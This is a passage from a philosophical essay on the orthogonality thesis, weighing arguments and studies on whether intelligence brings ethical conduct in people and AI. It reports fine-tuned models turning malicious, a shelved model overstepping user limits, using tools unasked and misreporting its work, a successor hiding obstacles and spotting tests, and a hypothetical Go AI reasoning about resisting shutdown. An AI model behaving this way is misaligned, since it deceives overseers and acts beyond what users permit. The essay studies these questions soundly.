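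Part of the thesis follows from this definition. If intelligence is only skill at finding means, no final goal is unintelligent in itself, and a better planner need not have better goals. This is why Bostrom isn't troubled by Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, who may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning.

But a definition can't establish that such agents are possible. Height and weight are defined separately, yet no adult two metres tall weighs five kilos. Similarly, being very good at finding ways to achieve goals might require having decent goals, even though the word "intelligence" doesn't imply this.

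### Could such agents exist?

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't about the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complicated to use. For example, he excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, and a reward can represent any measurable goal. He then imagines asking a similar agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design works, a real agent with that goal is possible, even though the agent that designed it could not exist.

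Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that the design would fail for some goals, and that a human society with huge resources would fail to build such a machine even if it tried for a million years. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. The trickster could ask it whom to phone, when, and what to say. The trickster and the oracle together would be a superintelligent thief. To rule this out, a critic would have to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop working for people with bad goals. The second claim is hard to believe about a system that only makes predictions.

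Armstrong admits that he hasn't proved the thesis for machines that people could build. Training might push all of them towards similar goals. But he points out that designers with bad goals would try hard to prevent this. And if a machine's goals drifted anyway, we would still need a reason to expect them to drift towards morality rather than in many different directions.

These arguments make the thesis more than a matter of definition. But AIXI can't revise the reward it maximises, and the oracle only answers questions. So a critic could accept that an agent can be very good at planning and have bad goals, but insist that an agent with all of a human's intellectual abilities would also think about its goals.

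### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon make this criticism as part of a wider attack on the following argument, which they regard as the standard case for existential risk from AI:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

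They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, and premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to pursue them. If so, the argument is invalid. Someone could similarly argue that feathers are light, that light travels at 300,000 kilometres a second, and that feathers therefore travel at that speed.

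Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one kind of intelligence throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and change them. Müller and Cannon consider four ways to defend the premise. Perhaps intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, or can but don't, or reflect but never revise them, or revise them but don't act on the result. They reply that humans do sometimes reflect, revise their goals and act accordingly.

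If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they aren't dangerous, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account its power supply, its opponent and the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon think that looking beyond a task in this way is a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

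To show the difficulty, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard view, they say, it could have these four thoughts:

1. I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to get the money.
2. I can't win if someone turns me off.
3. The more I dominate the world, the better my chances.
4. I should kill all humans, because that would help me win.

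But it supposedly could not have these ten:

5. Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
6. I am responsible for what I do.
7. Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may make them suffer and violate their rights.
8. Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility.
9. Other things being equal, it is better to keep a promise than to break it.
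10. Stabbing my opponent would hurt them, so other things being equal I should avoid it.
11. Some things matter more than my winning at Go.
12. It is better for goals to fit together than to conflict.
13. Not all goals are equally good.
14. The greatest overall utility is better than the least.

Müller and Cannon think it would be arbitrary for the machine's thinking to stop after the first four. If it can realise that it needs electricity, they see no reason it couldn't also realise that winning at Go may not matter.

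A machine that plans to kill people could still have some of the ten thoughts, at least in part. It would have to know a great deal about what hurts people, so it could easily have the factual parts of thoughts 7 and 10. Thought 12 could even help it succeed, since inconsistent preferences can make an agent waste its resources. Bostrom has no reason to deny that the machine could have thought 12 and the factual parts of the other two.

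It may also be less arbitrary to draw the line between changing instrumental goals and questioning final ones. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier following orders, and general intelligence to a general who may give up a battle to win the war. The general changes an instrumental goal without having to question her final goal of winning the war. The Go machine does the same when it stops studying openings and starts guarding its power supply.

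People sometimes revise their final goals, but this doesn't show that the new goals are better. The mathematician Ted Kaczynski, one of Armstrong's examples of scientists who did evil things, killed three people with home-made bombs and wrote a long essay defending his aims. If we say he reflected badly just because he reached bad goals, we make it true by definition that good reflection leads to good goals.

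### Two possible repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the standard argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If that were true, even a generally intelligent machine could keep any goal, because it would have nothing to discover by reflecting. Müller and Cannon object that defenders of the argument neither state nor justify this assumption. Relativists would also have to admit that human extinction is bad only in their own ethics and might be good in someone else's.

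The orthogonality thesis doesn't require relativism, however. Even if some goals are objectively better than others, an intelligent agent could still have one of the worse ones.

The other repair is to assume that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, so that it would know its goal was wrong but have no desire to change it. Müller and Cannon question whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. But an agent that lacks moral motivation can still have other kinds. The trickster, for example, is motivated to make the phone call even though the pensioner's distress doesn't move him.

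They also say that this assumption makes the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But the assumption seems to support the thesis, because a machine that knows its goal is bad and keeps it is the kind of agent the thesis allows.

### Judging a goal by that same goal

Olle Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since it would be better than humans at virtually everything. He thinks it would act on any goal it adopted, because he defines an AI's "goal" as whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, but expects that reflection would rarely change them.

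Suppose a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs some standard to compare the two, and while it is deciding, its only goal is still to maximise paperclips. It therefore judges each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and the goal it already has usually leads to more.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't use a more fundamental standard of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had the final goal of maximising paperclips, and that its goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer comes close to making his conclusion true by definition, because if any goal that an agent gives up after reflection was never its final goal, no case could count against it.

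He does allow that an agent might change its final goal in some cases. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it could find, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser would accept, because this would result in more paperclips. Bostrom gives less violent examples. An agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others would trust it, or it might already want to become the kind of agent that values compassion. But the same reasoning could lead an agent to give up a good goal for a bad one, if the more powerful machine preferred paperclips to ecosystems.

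Häggström's answer to the list of thoughts depends on what it means for a thought to be accessible. A superintelligence could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, since humans can, but that doesn't mean it could come to believe it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, Häggström says, the claim about killing humans is also false, as long as their deaths don't affect the number of victories.

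But this reading changes the meaning of "bad". If the pensioner tells the trickster that he has done something bad, he doesn't refute her by pointing out that he got the money, because she didn't mean that the call was bad for him.

A simpler reply to Müller and Cannon is that an agent can consider a moral claim, and even believe it, without being moved by it. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent can have, and those goals are different from its beliefs about ethics. AlphaGo+++ could therefore have all fourteen thoughts, reason well about the last ten and still try to win whatever the consequences. Bostrom had already accepted something similar in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), writing that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". This reply works unless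 moral beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them.

### If there are moral truths to discover

A moral realist might say that they do. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, quotes a version of the argument from the academic John Danaher:

1. Some true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who has them.
2. More intelligent agents have more true beliefs.
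3. So there are some goals that a superintelligence must have, and others that it can't have.
4. If true moral beliefs are among those that motivate, a sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Bostrom has three replies. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override what its moral beliefs motivate it to do. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

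Danaher expects a committed realist to answer the first reply by saying that moral beliefs would themselves be overwhelming. He has trouble imagining the alien agent, and it is hard to see how something could plan without anything like a desire. He thinks the remaining reply is the hardest to defeat. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is about getting what one wants, and an agent may not need true beliefs about every subject to do that.

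The realist could answer that the same ability to reason applies across subjects. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to be good at mathematics, and nobody can see or touch a mathematical truth. If the machine can discover those truths by thinking, perhaps it can discover moral truths in the same way.

But a mathematical mistake tends to cause trouble, such as a contradiction or a collapsed bridge. The trickster's values needn't cause him trouble, since they are as consistent as those of the pensioner's guardian. To conclude that intelligence leads to morality, the realist has to show that intelligence includes some ability to recognise moral truths as well as the ability to avoid contradictions.

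A machine could predict how people will behave without having moral knowledge. It would have to know what people think is wrong, but it wouldn't have to share their views. An atheist can predict when Muslims will fast without believing that God requires it, and a machine could similarly predict people's outrage without thinking it justified.

Häggström concedes that his argument would largely fail if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and whoever learns them has to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

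Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between these extremes, in which reflection might lead to any of several stable goals. Reflection might, for instance, rule out counting sand but leave both the trickster's greed and the guardian's loyalty intact.

Even if intelligence led a machine to follow the true morality, humans might not survive. If that morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might turn all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way.

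### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from a premise Bostrom already accepts, that programmers can't fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even the goal of making paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that nobody can use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. The machine would therefore have to learn part of its final goal.

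Learning a goal requires some standard for judging one goal better than another. If the machine already has one, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has none, any change of goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma", and in *Machines learning values* (2020) he again lists it among the problems of getting a machine to learn human values.

Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to resolve the conflict. But coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself. Petersen compares this with the change in Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer more than money. Even if Scrooge always wanted happiness and merely found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing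 a new final goal.

This is a good objection to Bostrom and Häggström's sharp distinction between final and instrumental goals. It applies best to agents whose goals are vague, as most people's are, and doesn't apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as calculating the digits of pi.

Petersen doesn't think coherence is enough for ethics. He mentions Allan Gibbard's objection to Korsgaard, that a perfectly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. But he thinks a superintelligence would also have certain beliefs that, together with coherence, would make it ethical. His argument starts with how an agent's goals fit together over time.

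Petersen discusses Hortense, Sharon Street's name for the version of Parfit's character who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays but cares about it once Tuesday arrives. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will try to cancel her painful operation, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals. Petersen points out that Hortense changes hers twice a week, so by Bostrom's standard she is bad at planning.

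This argument works against Hortense, but not against someone whose bad goals are stable. The trickster wants the money on Friday and is still pleased to have it on Monday. Coherence would lead to ethics only if it covered other people's goals as well as the agent's own future ones. It might cover them if shared goals are what make someone a single agent over time, because the boundary between agents would then be less sharp. But the trickster would then be closer to his accomplice, who shares his goals, than to the pensioner.

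### Does accomplishing goals include revising them?

Under Tegmark's definition, accomplishing a goal includes revising the instrumental goals that serve it. If the bank starts closing earlier on Fridays, the trickster has to phone earlier. But if he comes to pity pensioners and stops robbing them, he has given up his final goal of getting their money instead of accomplishing it. Giving up a final goal doesn't count as intelligence under Tegmark's definition.

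Tegmark's definition covers goals that an agent could accomplish if it tried, and one such goal is to find out which goals are worth having and adopt them. A generally intelligent agent in his sense can accomplish virtually any goal, so it could presumably accomplish this one too. This ability is much of what Müller and Cannon mean by general intelligence. But an agent that can reflect on its goals may not do so, or may not care about what it finds. A single concept of intelligence could therefore fit both premises of the argument they criticise.

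Bryson's definition fits their examples better than Tegmark's does. An adult who lets a child win at chess, or leaves the game because the smoke alarm has gone off, has seen what the situation calls for and done it. Whether the definition also covers revising final goals depends on what makes an action right. If the standard is the agent's present goal, it is right for the paperclip maximiser to change its goal when a stronger machine threatens it, but not because ecosystems matter more than paperclips. If the standard is the balance of reasons, keeping a worthless goal could be a failure of intelligence. Bryson can't require every intelligent agent to meet that second standard, though, because her definition counts a thermostat as intelligent, and a thermostat can't evaluate whether twenty degrees is worth maintaining.

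## Do more intelligent people and AI systems behave more ethically?

Even a strong correlation between intelligence and good conduct wouldn't mean that either definition contains ethics, because one capable wrongdoer is enough for a definition to fail the conduct test.

Many capable people have done wrong. During the Nuremberg trial of 1945–46, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading Nazi defendants an IQ test. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of its Jews to their deaths, scored 141, which only about three people in a thousand reach. Hermann Göring scored 138. Neither Tegmark nor Bryson defines intelligence as IQ, but Seyss-Inquart also ran an occupied country for five years, which is a complex goal.

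Correlations can still tell us what to expect of a stranger. If intelligence and honesty had a correlation of .20 and both followed a bell curve, guessing that the more intelligent of two people was the more honest would be right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. That difference is useful to an employer hiring thousands of people, but of very little use to a pensioner deciding whether to trust one caller.

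### Moral reasoning and moral views

Someone can reason well about moral problems, or hold decent views, without behaving decently, so psychologists have to measure these things separately.

The Defining Issues Test, which James Rest developed in the 1970s, is a common test of moral reasoning. People read dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford in order to save his dying wife, and pick the considerations that matter most. They score well if they put rights and fair principles above punishment or what the neighbours will think. Rest reported correlations of roughly .20 to .50 between scores and measures of cognitive ability. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) found that gifted teenagers outscored their age group, and thought verbal ability explained the difference.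 The trickster would probably score well too, because he knows which answers sound principled.

Intelligence is also correlated with certain moral and political views. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, followed 7,070 British people born in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were more likely at thirty to oppose racism, support women who work and trust the democratic system. Education explained part of the link. The title describes these views as enlightened, which is easier to accept for opposition to racism than for political trust.

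People may also endorse a principle without supporting policies that would carry it out. Geoffrey Wodtke's *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016) used American survey data to compare white people with high and low scores on a vocabulary test. The high scorers were less prejudiced and more likely to favour racial equality in principle. But they were no more likely to support laws against housing discrimination, and less likely to support busing children to integrated schools. People can oppose busing for decent reasons, so this doesn't prove hypocrisy, but it suggests that stated principles are a poor guide to what people will accept in practice.

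### Crime and dice

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) is probably the largest study of intelligence and conduct. The researchers matched 700,514 Swedish men's cognitive test scores at conscription with the national register of convictions. Men with lower scores were more likely to have a conviction for a violent crime, and the link hardly changed after the researchers adjusted for the family's social position.

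However, clever boys may grow up in calmer homes, in ways that income and occupation don't capture. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share parents and usually a home. The association was about half as strong between full brothers (a coefficient of −0.10) as among all the men (−0.19). Family background seems to explain much of the link but not all of it.

A register of convictions also omits offenders who were never caught. Nobody traced the trickster, so a study based on the register would count him as law-abiding. If clever criminals are harder to catch, some of the apparent virtue of clever people is skill at avoiding the police.

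Ruffle and Tobol (2017) avoided this problem in *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*. They asked 427 Israeli soldiers to roll a die in private and report the result, and each point they reported let them leave the base half an hour earlier. No one could tell whether a particular soldier had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average in a group reveals lying. Soldiers with higher entrance scores were more honest on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same among 156 civilians whom they paid in cash.

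This is better evidence than the convictions, because the soldiers could lie without risk. But the most a soldier could gain by lying was two and a half hours, and people who report a die roll honestly may still cheat on their taxes.

Some of the good behaviour of clever people is probably calculated self-interest. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma in groups of higher or lower intelligence. The more intelligent groups ended up cooperating much more, especially in games where cheating brought an immediate gain but a larger loss later. Such cooperation helps people who deal with each other regularly, but it doesn't protect those who can't retaliate.

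### Whether ethicists behave better

In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) tested whether ethics professors behave better than other professors, as they should if thinking hard about morality improves people. They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers with other specialities and 167 professors from other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also check what people actually did.

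The ethicists had stricter views on some questions but did not behave clearly better on any. The best example is eating meat, where about 60 per cent of the ethicists thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the remaining professors. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the remaining professors. On giving to charity, the ethicists' behaviour matched their stated views less closely than that of either other group.

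Schwitzgebel's earlier study, *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), found that obscure ethics books, which mostly specialists borrow, were about 50 per cent more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. But students may have taken many of them, and missing books aren't always stolen.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where the ethicists had stricter views and reported eating less meat.

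These surveys test whether experts in moral reasoning behave better. They provide little evidence about intelligence, since ethicists are presumably no more intelligent than chemists. They also can't rule out that the ethicists would have behaved worse in another career.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that avoids that problem. The researchers assigned 1,332 students to a reading and a discussion class on either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving, then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Before the class, 52 per cent of the larger purchases in each group contained meat. Afterwards the share was 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat and still 52 per cent among the others. So moral argument can change what people do, by a modest amount and over a short period.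 It may have worked by reminding students of sympathies they already had, in which case it would not influence someone who has none.

### Larger models and the Moral Machine

Researchers can compare many AI systems on identical questions more easily than they can compare many people. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested whether larger language models make moral judgments closer to those of humans. He compared 75 versions of models, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

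His benchmark was the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. Takemoto gave the models up to 10,000 such dilemmas, varying nine factors, including the potential victims' age and number, whether they were humans or pets, and whether they were crossing legally. He measured how much each factor shifted a model's choices. The nine results form a profile, and he calculated *D*, the straight-line distance in nine dimensions between that profile and the human one.

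Distance fell as size, *S*, increased, roughly according to

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Ten times as many parameters cut the distance by about 21 per cent (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving it would take about a thousand times as many. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (R² = 0.50), so a small model can still do better than a large one.

Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, mostly when the models were small. According to Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning brings a model with one billion parameters about 30 per cent closer and one with 100 billion about 9 per cent closer.

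Takemoto's earlier study with Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), also found this trend. Among models whose size is public, the correlation between size and distance from human judgments was −0.54. The trend didn't hold in some families of models. For example, a few of Google's larger Gemma models were further from human judgments than smaller ones.

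Agreeing more closely with people doesn't always make a model more ethical, though. Moral Machine participants tended to spare high-status characters over low-status ones, and fit people over fat ones, so a model that gave a homeless man's life the same weight as an executive's would score lower. Takemoto states that he measures agreement with an average of mostly Western participants, not with a universal moral standard.

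The models were also only answering questions about hypothetical dilemmas. A model can give the most popular answer to every dilemma and still deceive its user. The results therefore bear at most on the understanding test, and even there they are weak evidence, because a system can reproduce people's preferences without understanding any reason for them.

### Why training muddies the comparison

After a language model has learned from text, companies usually train it further before release to make it helpful and inoffensive, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the ones they prefer. Takemoto mostly tested models with this further training, because models without it often give unusable answers to conversational questions. A company that can afford to build a model with 1,000 billion parameters can also afford a great deal of this training. If larger models also get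 more moral training, we can't determine whether size or training improved the answers by comparing finished products.

Takemoto tried to isolate the effect of a model's size. He controlled for model family and found that release date made no difference once he accounted for size. But 95 per cent of his models came out in 2024 and 2025, and release date is a poor measure of how much effort a company put into making a model behave well. He concedes that isolating the effect of size would require controlled experiments, which are impractical with models this big.

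Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, go further and say that the correlation comes largely from deliberate safety work. They are probably right, though they don't offer an experiment that proves it. A direct test would compare large and small models that had received the same moral training, or none.

Researchers can more easily do the reverse and change a model's training while keeping its size the same. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. None of the examples mentioned ethics. The resulting model gave malicious advice and declared that AI should enslave humans, in response to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers of this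 sort about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

In a second version, the user requested the insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was just as insecure, but the model's other answers stayed normal. So the damage seems to have come from training on examples of betraying a user, not from the insecure code itself.

Other researchers have found the same effect in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to about 41 per cent and its score on an honesty test fell from 56 to 46 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists other triggers, including bad medical advice and rewards earned by cheating on tasks.

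Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the effect varies from one question to another. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that later harmless training could hide the effect, so that models behaved well on general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original bad examples.

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice can make its conduct much worse in other areas too, even though its size stays the same. This is strong evidence that size doesn't settle how a model behaves. Training a model to be decent in one area might likewise make it decent in others, but that decency would come from the training, and a company with other aims could leave out that training.

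### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the previous model but less well behaved. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at keeping within the limits that users set, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model misreported what it had done in some tests, and that OpenAI found more of what it calls deceptive behaviour than in the previous model.

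OpenAI had also been trying to stop its models from giving up before they finish a task. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it is hard to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its permissions. These goals conflict because, if "the right thing" is whatever completes the task, asking for permission is often just a delay.

OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it launched in November and that the company presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's safety report on it. On most alignment tests, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model before the shelved one, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed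 more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

This evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's own tests, and one company's products over a few months are too little to establish a trend. The case does show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave better, even when the company is trying to improve both ability and conduct. Bryson would say that only OpenAI, not the model, could have done anything morally wrong.

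### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Many people seem to expect intelligence to come with morality. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies of this expectation, publishing their plans before they collected the data. They report 3,895 participants in total, but the sample sizes they list for the separate studies add up to 3,913.

In two of the four pilot studies, people read that AI in general, or one particular AI, was either very intelligent or not very intelligent. In the other two, they read about an ordinary AI that a sudden breakthrough had made either much more intelligent or much more moral. People who read about more intelligent AI also expected it to be more moral.

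The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom. In Study 1a, each participant read that one of them was extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, then rated that agent on scales from 1 to 7. In Study 1b, participants rated an agent with very little intelligence or morality, then rated it again after a breakthrough, which was a pill for Tom and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI.

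Myers and Everett realised that "moral" could mean two things in these ratings. An agent might be good at understanding moral norms and predicting what will hurt people, which they call moral competence. Or it might care about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, which they call moral motivation. One could reasonably expect moral competence to improve with intelligence, but according to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee moral motivation.

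Participants in Studies 2a, 2b and 3 therefore answered separate questions about competence and motivation. They were also told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was pursuing. That is nearly Tegmark's definition, so these studies come close to testing whether people read ethics into it.

They did. The table gives the main results of making an agent more intelligent. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that the change accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors in the analysis. Cohen's *d* is the size of a change in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally large. The figures for Studies 1a and 2a cover Tom and OmegaAI together, and those for 2b and 3 cover only OmegaAI.

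| Study | Participants | Perceived morality | Trust | Perceived danger of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Higher (ηp² = .11) | Higher | No effect |
| 1b | 739 | Higher, especially for the AI | Higher for the AI | No reduction |
| 2a | 353 | Competence higher (ηp² = .50), motivation higher (ηp² = .16) | Higher (ηp² = .19) | No effect |
| 2b | 362 | Competence higher, motivation higher (*d* = 1.07) | Higher (*d* = 1.05) | Slightly lower (*d* = −0.17) |
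| 3 | 365 | Competence higher (*d* = 1.25), motivation higher (*d* = 0.92) | Higher (*d* = 0.78) | Higher (*d* = 0.46) |

People expected competence to improve more than motivation, as one would hope. But they also expected a large gain in motivation, and in Study 2b the expected gain was about twice as large for OmegaAI as for Tom (*d* = 1.07 against 0.56). It should have been larger for Tom, because he belongs to a species that depends on cooperation, while nothing in the story gave OmegaAI a reason to care about anyone.

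Trust followed the same pattern. In Study 2b, the breakthrough made people trust OmegaAI much more but barely changed their trust in Tom. In Study 2a, people trusted the highly intelligent AI about as much as the highly intelligent man. In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked people directly what they expected the breakthrough to change. When they analysed the two parts of morality, competence and motivation, separately, people who expected a bigger gain in either one also expected a bigger gain in trustworthiness, although competence was a strong predictor only for the AI. When they put both into one analysis, a bigger expected gain in motivation still went with a bigger expected gain in trustworthiness, but a bigger expected gain in competence went with a slightly smaller one. That makes sense, because an agent that understands people perfectly but doesn't care about them fits the description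 of the trickster.

The results on danger are much less consistent. More intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in three of the pilots and in Study 3, made no difference in Studies 1a and 2a, and made it seem slightly safer in Study 2b, where the statistical evidence was about evenly balanced between a small effect and none. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has opposing effects on how dangerous a machine seems, since a more intelligent machine could do more harm but also seems less likely to want to. If so, people can trust a more intelligent machine more and also fear it more, so they aren't simply complacent.

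The studies have clear limits. Most participants were British, and they rated imaginary agents on a questionnaire rather than deciding whether to let a real system handle their money. The question might hardly make sense to Chewa speakers, whose word *nzelu* covers both cleverness and responsibility. Earlier research on people who enhance their brains with technology found the opposite, that superhuman ability made them seem less moral, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

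It is also unclear how firmly people hold the belief. Someone who has to rate OmegaAI's morality from 1 to 7, knowing only that it is brilliant, has little else to base a guess on. They can rate it higher than a stupid machine without believing that brilliance guarantees goodness. One of the questions about motivation may have encouraged higher ratings for the intelligent machine, because it asked whether the agent makes sure that it is unbiased and impartial, and avoiding bias takes skill as well as good will.

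Given what Takemoto found, the inference isn't absurd as a guess about the finished products that companies sell today. Myers and Everett worry that it is right for the wrong reason. If people credit intelligence with what safety training did, they may see less need to pay for the training, and the next intelligent system will then be less like the ones they came to trust. This prediction is plausible, but none of the nine studies asked participants whether they would spend less on safety.
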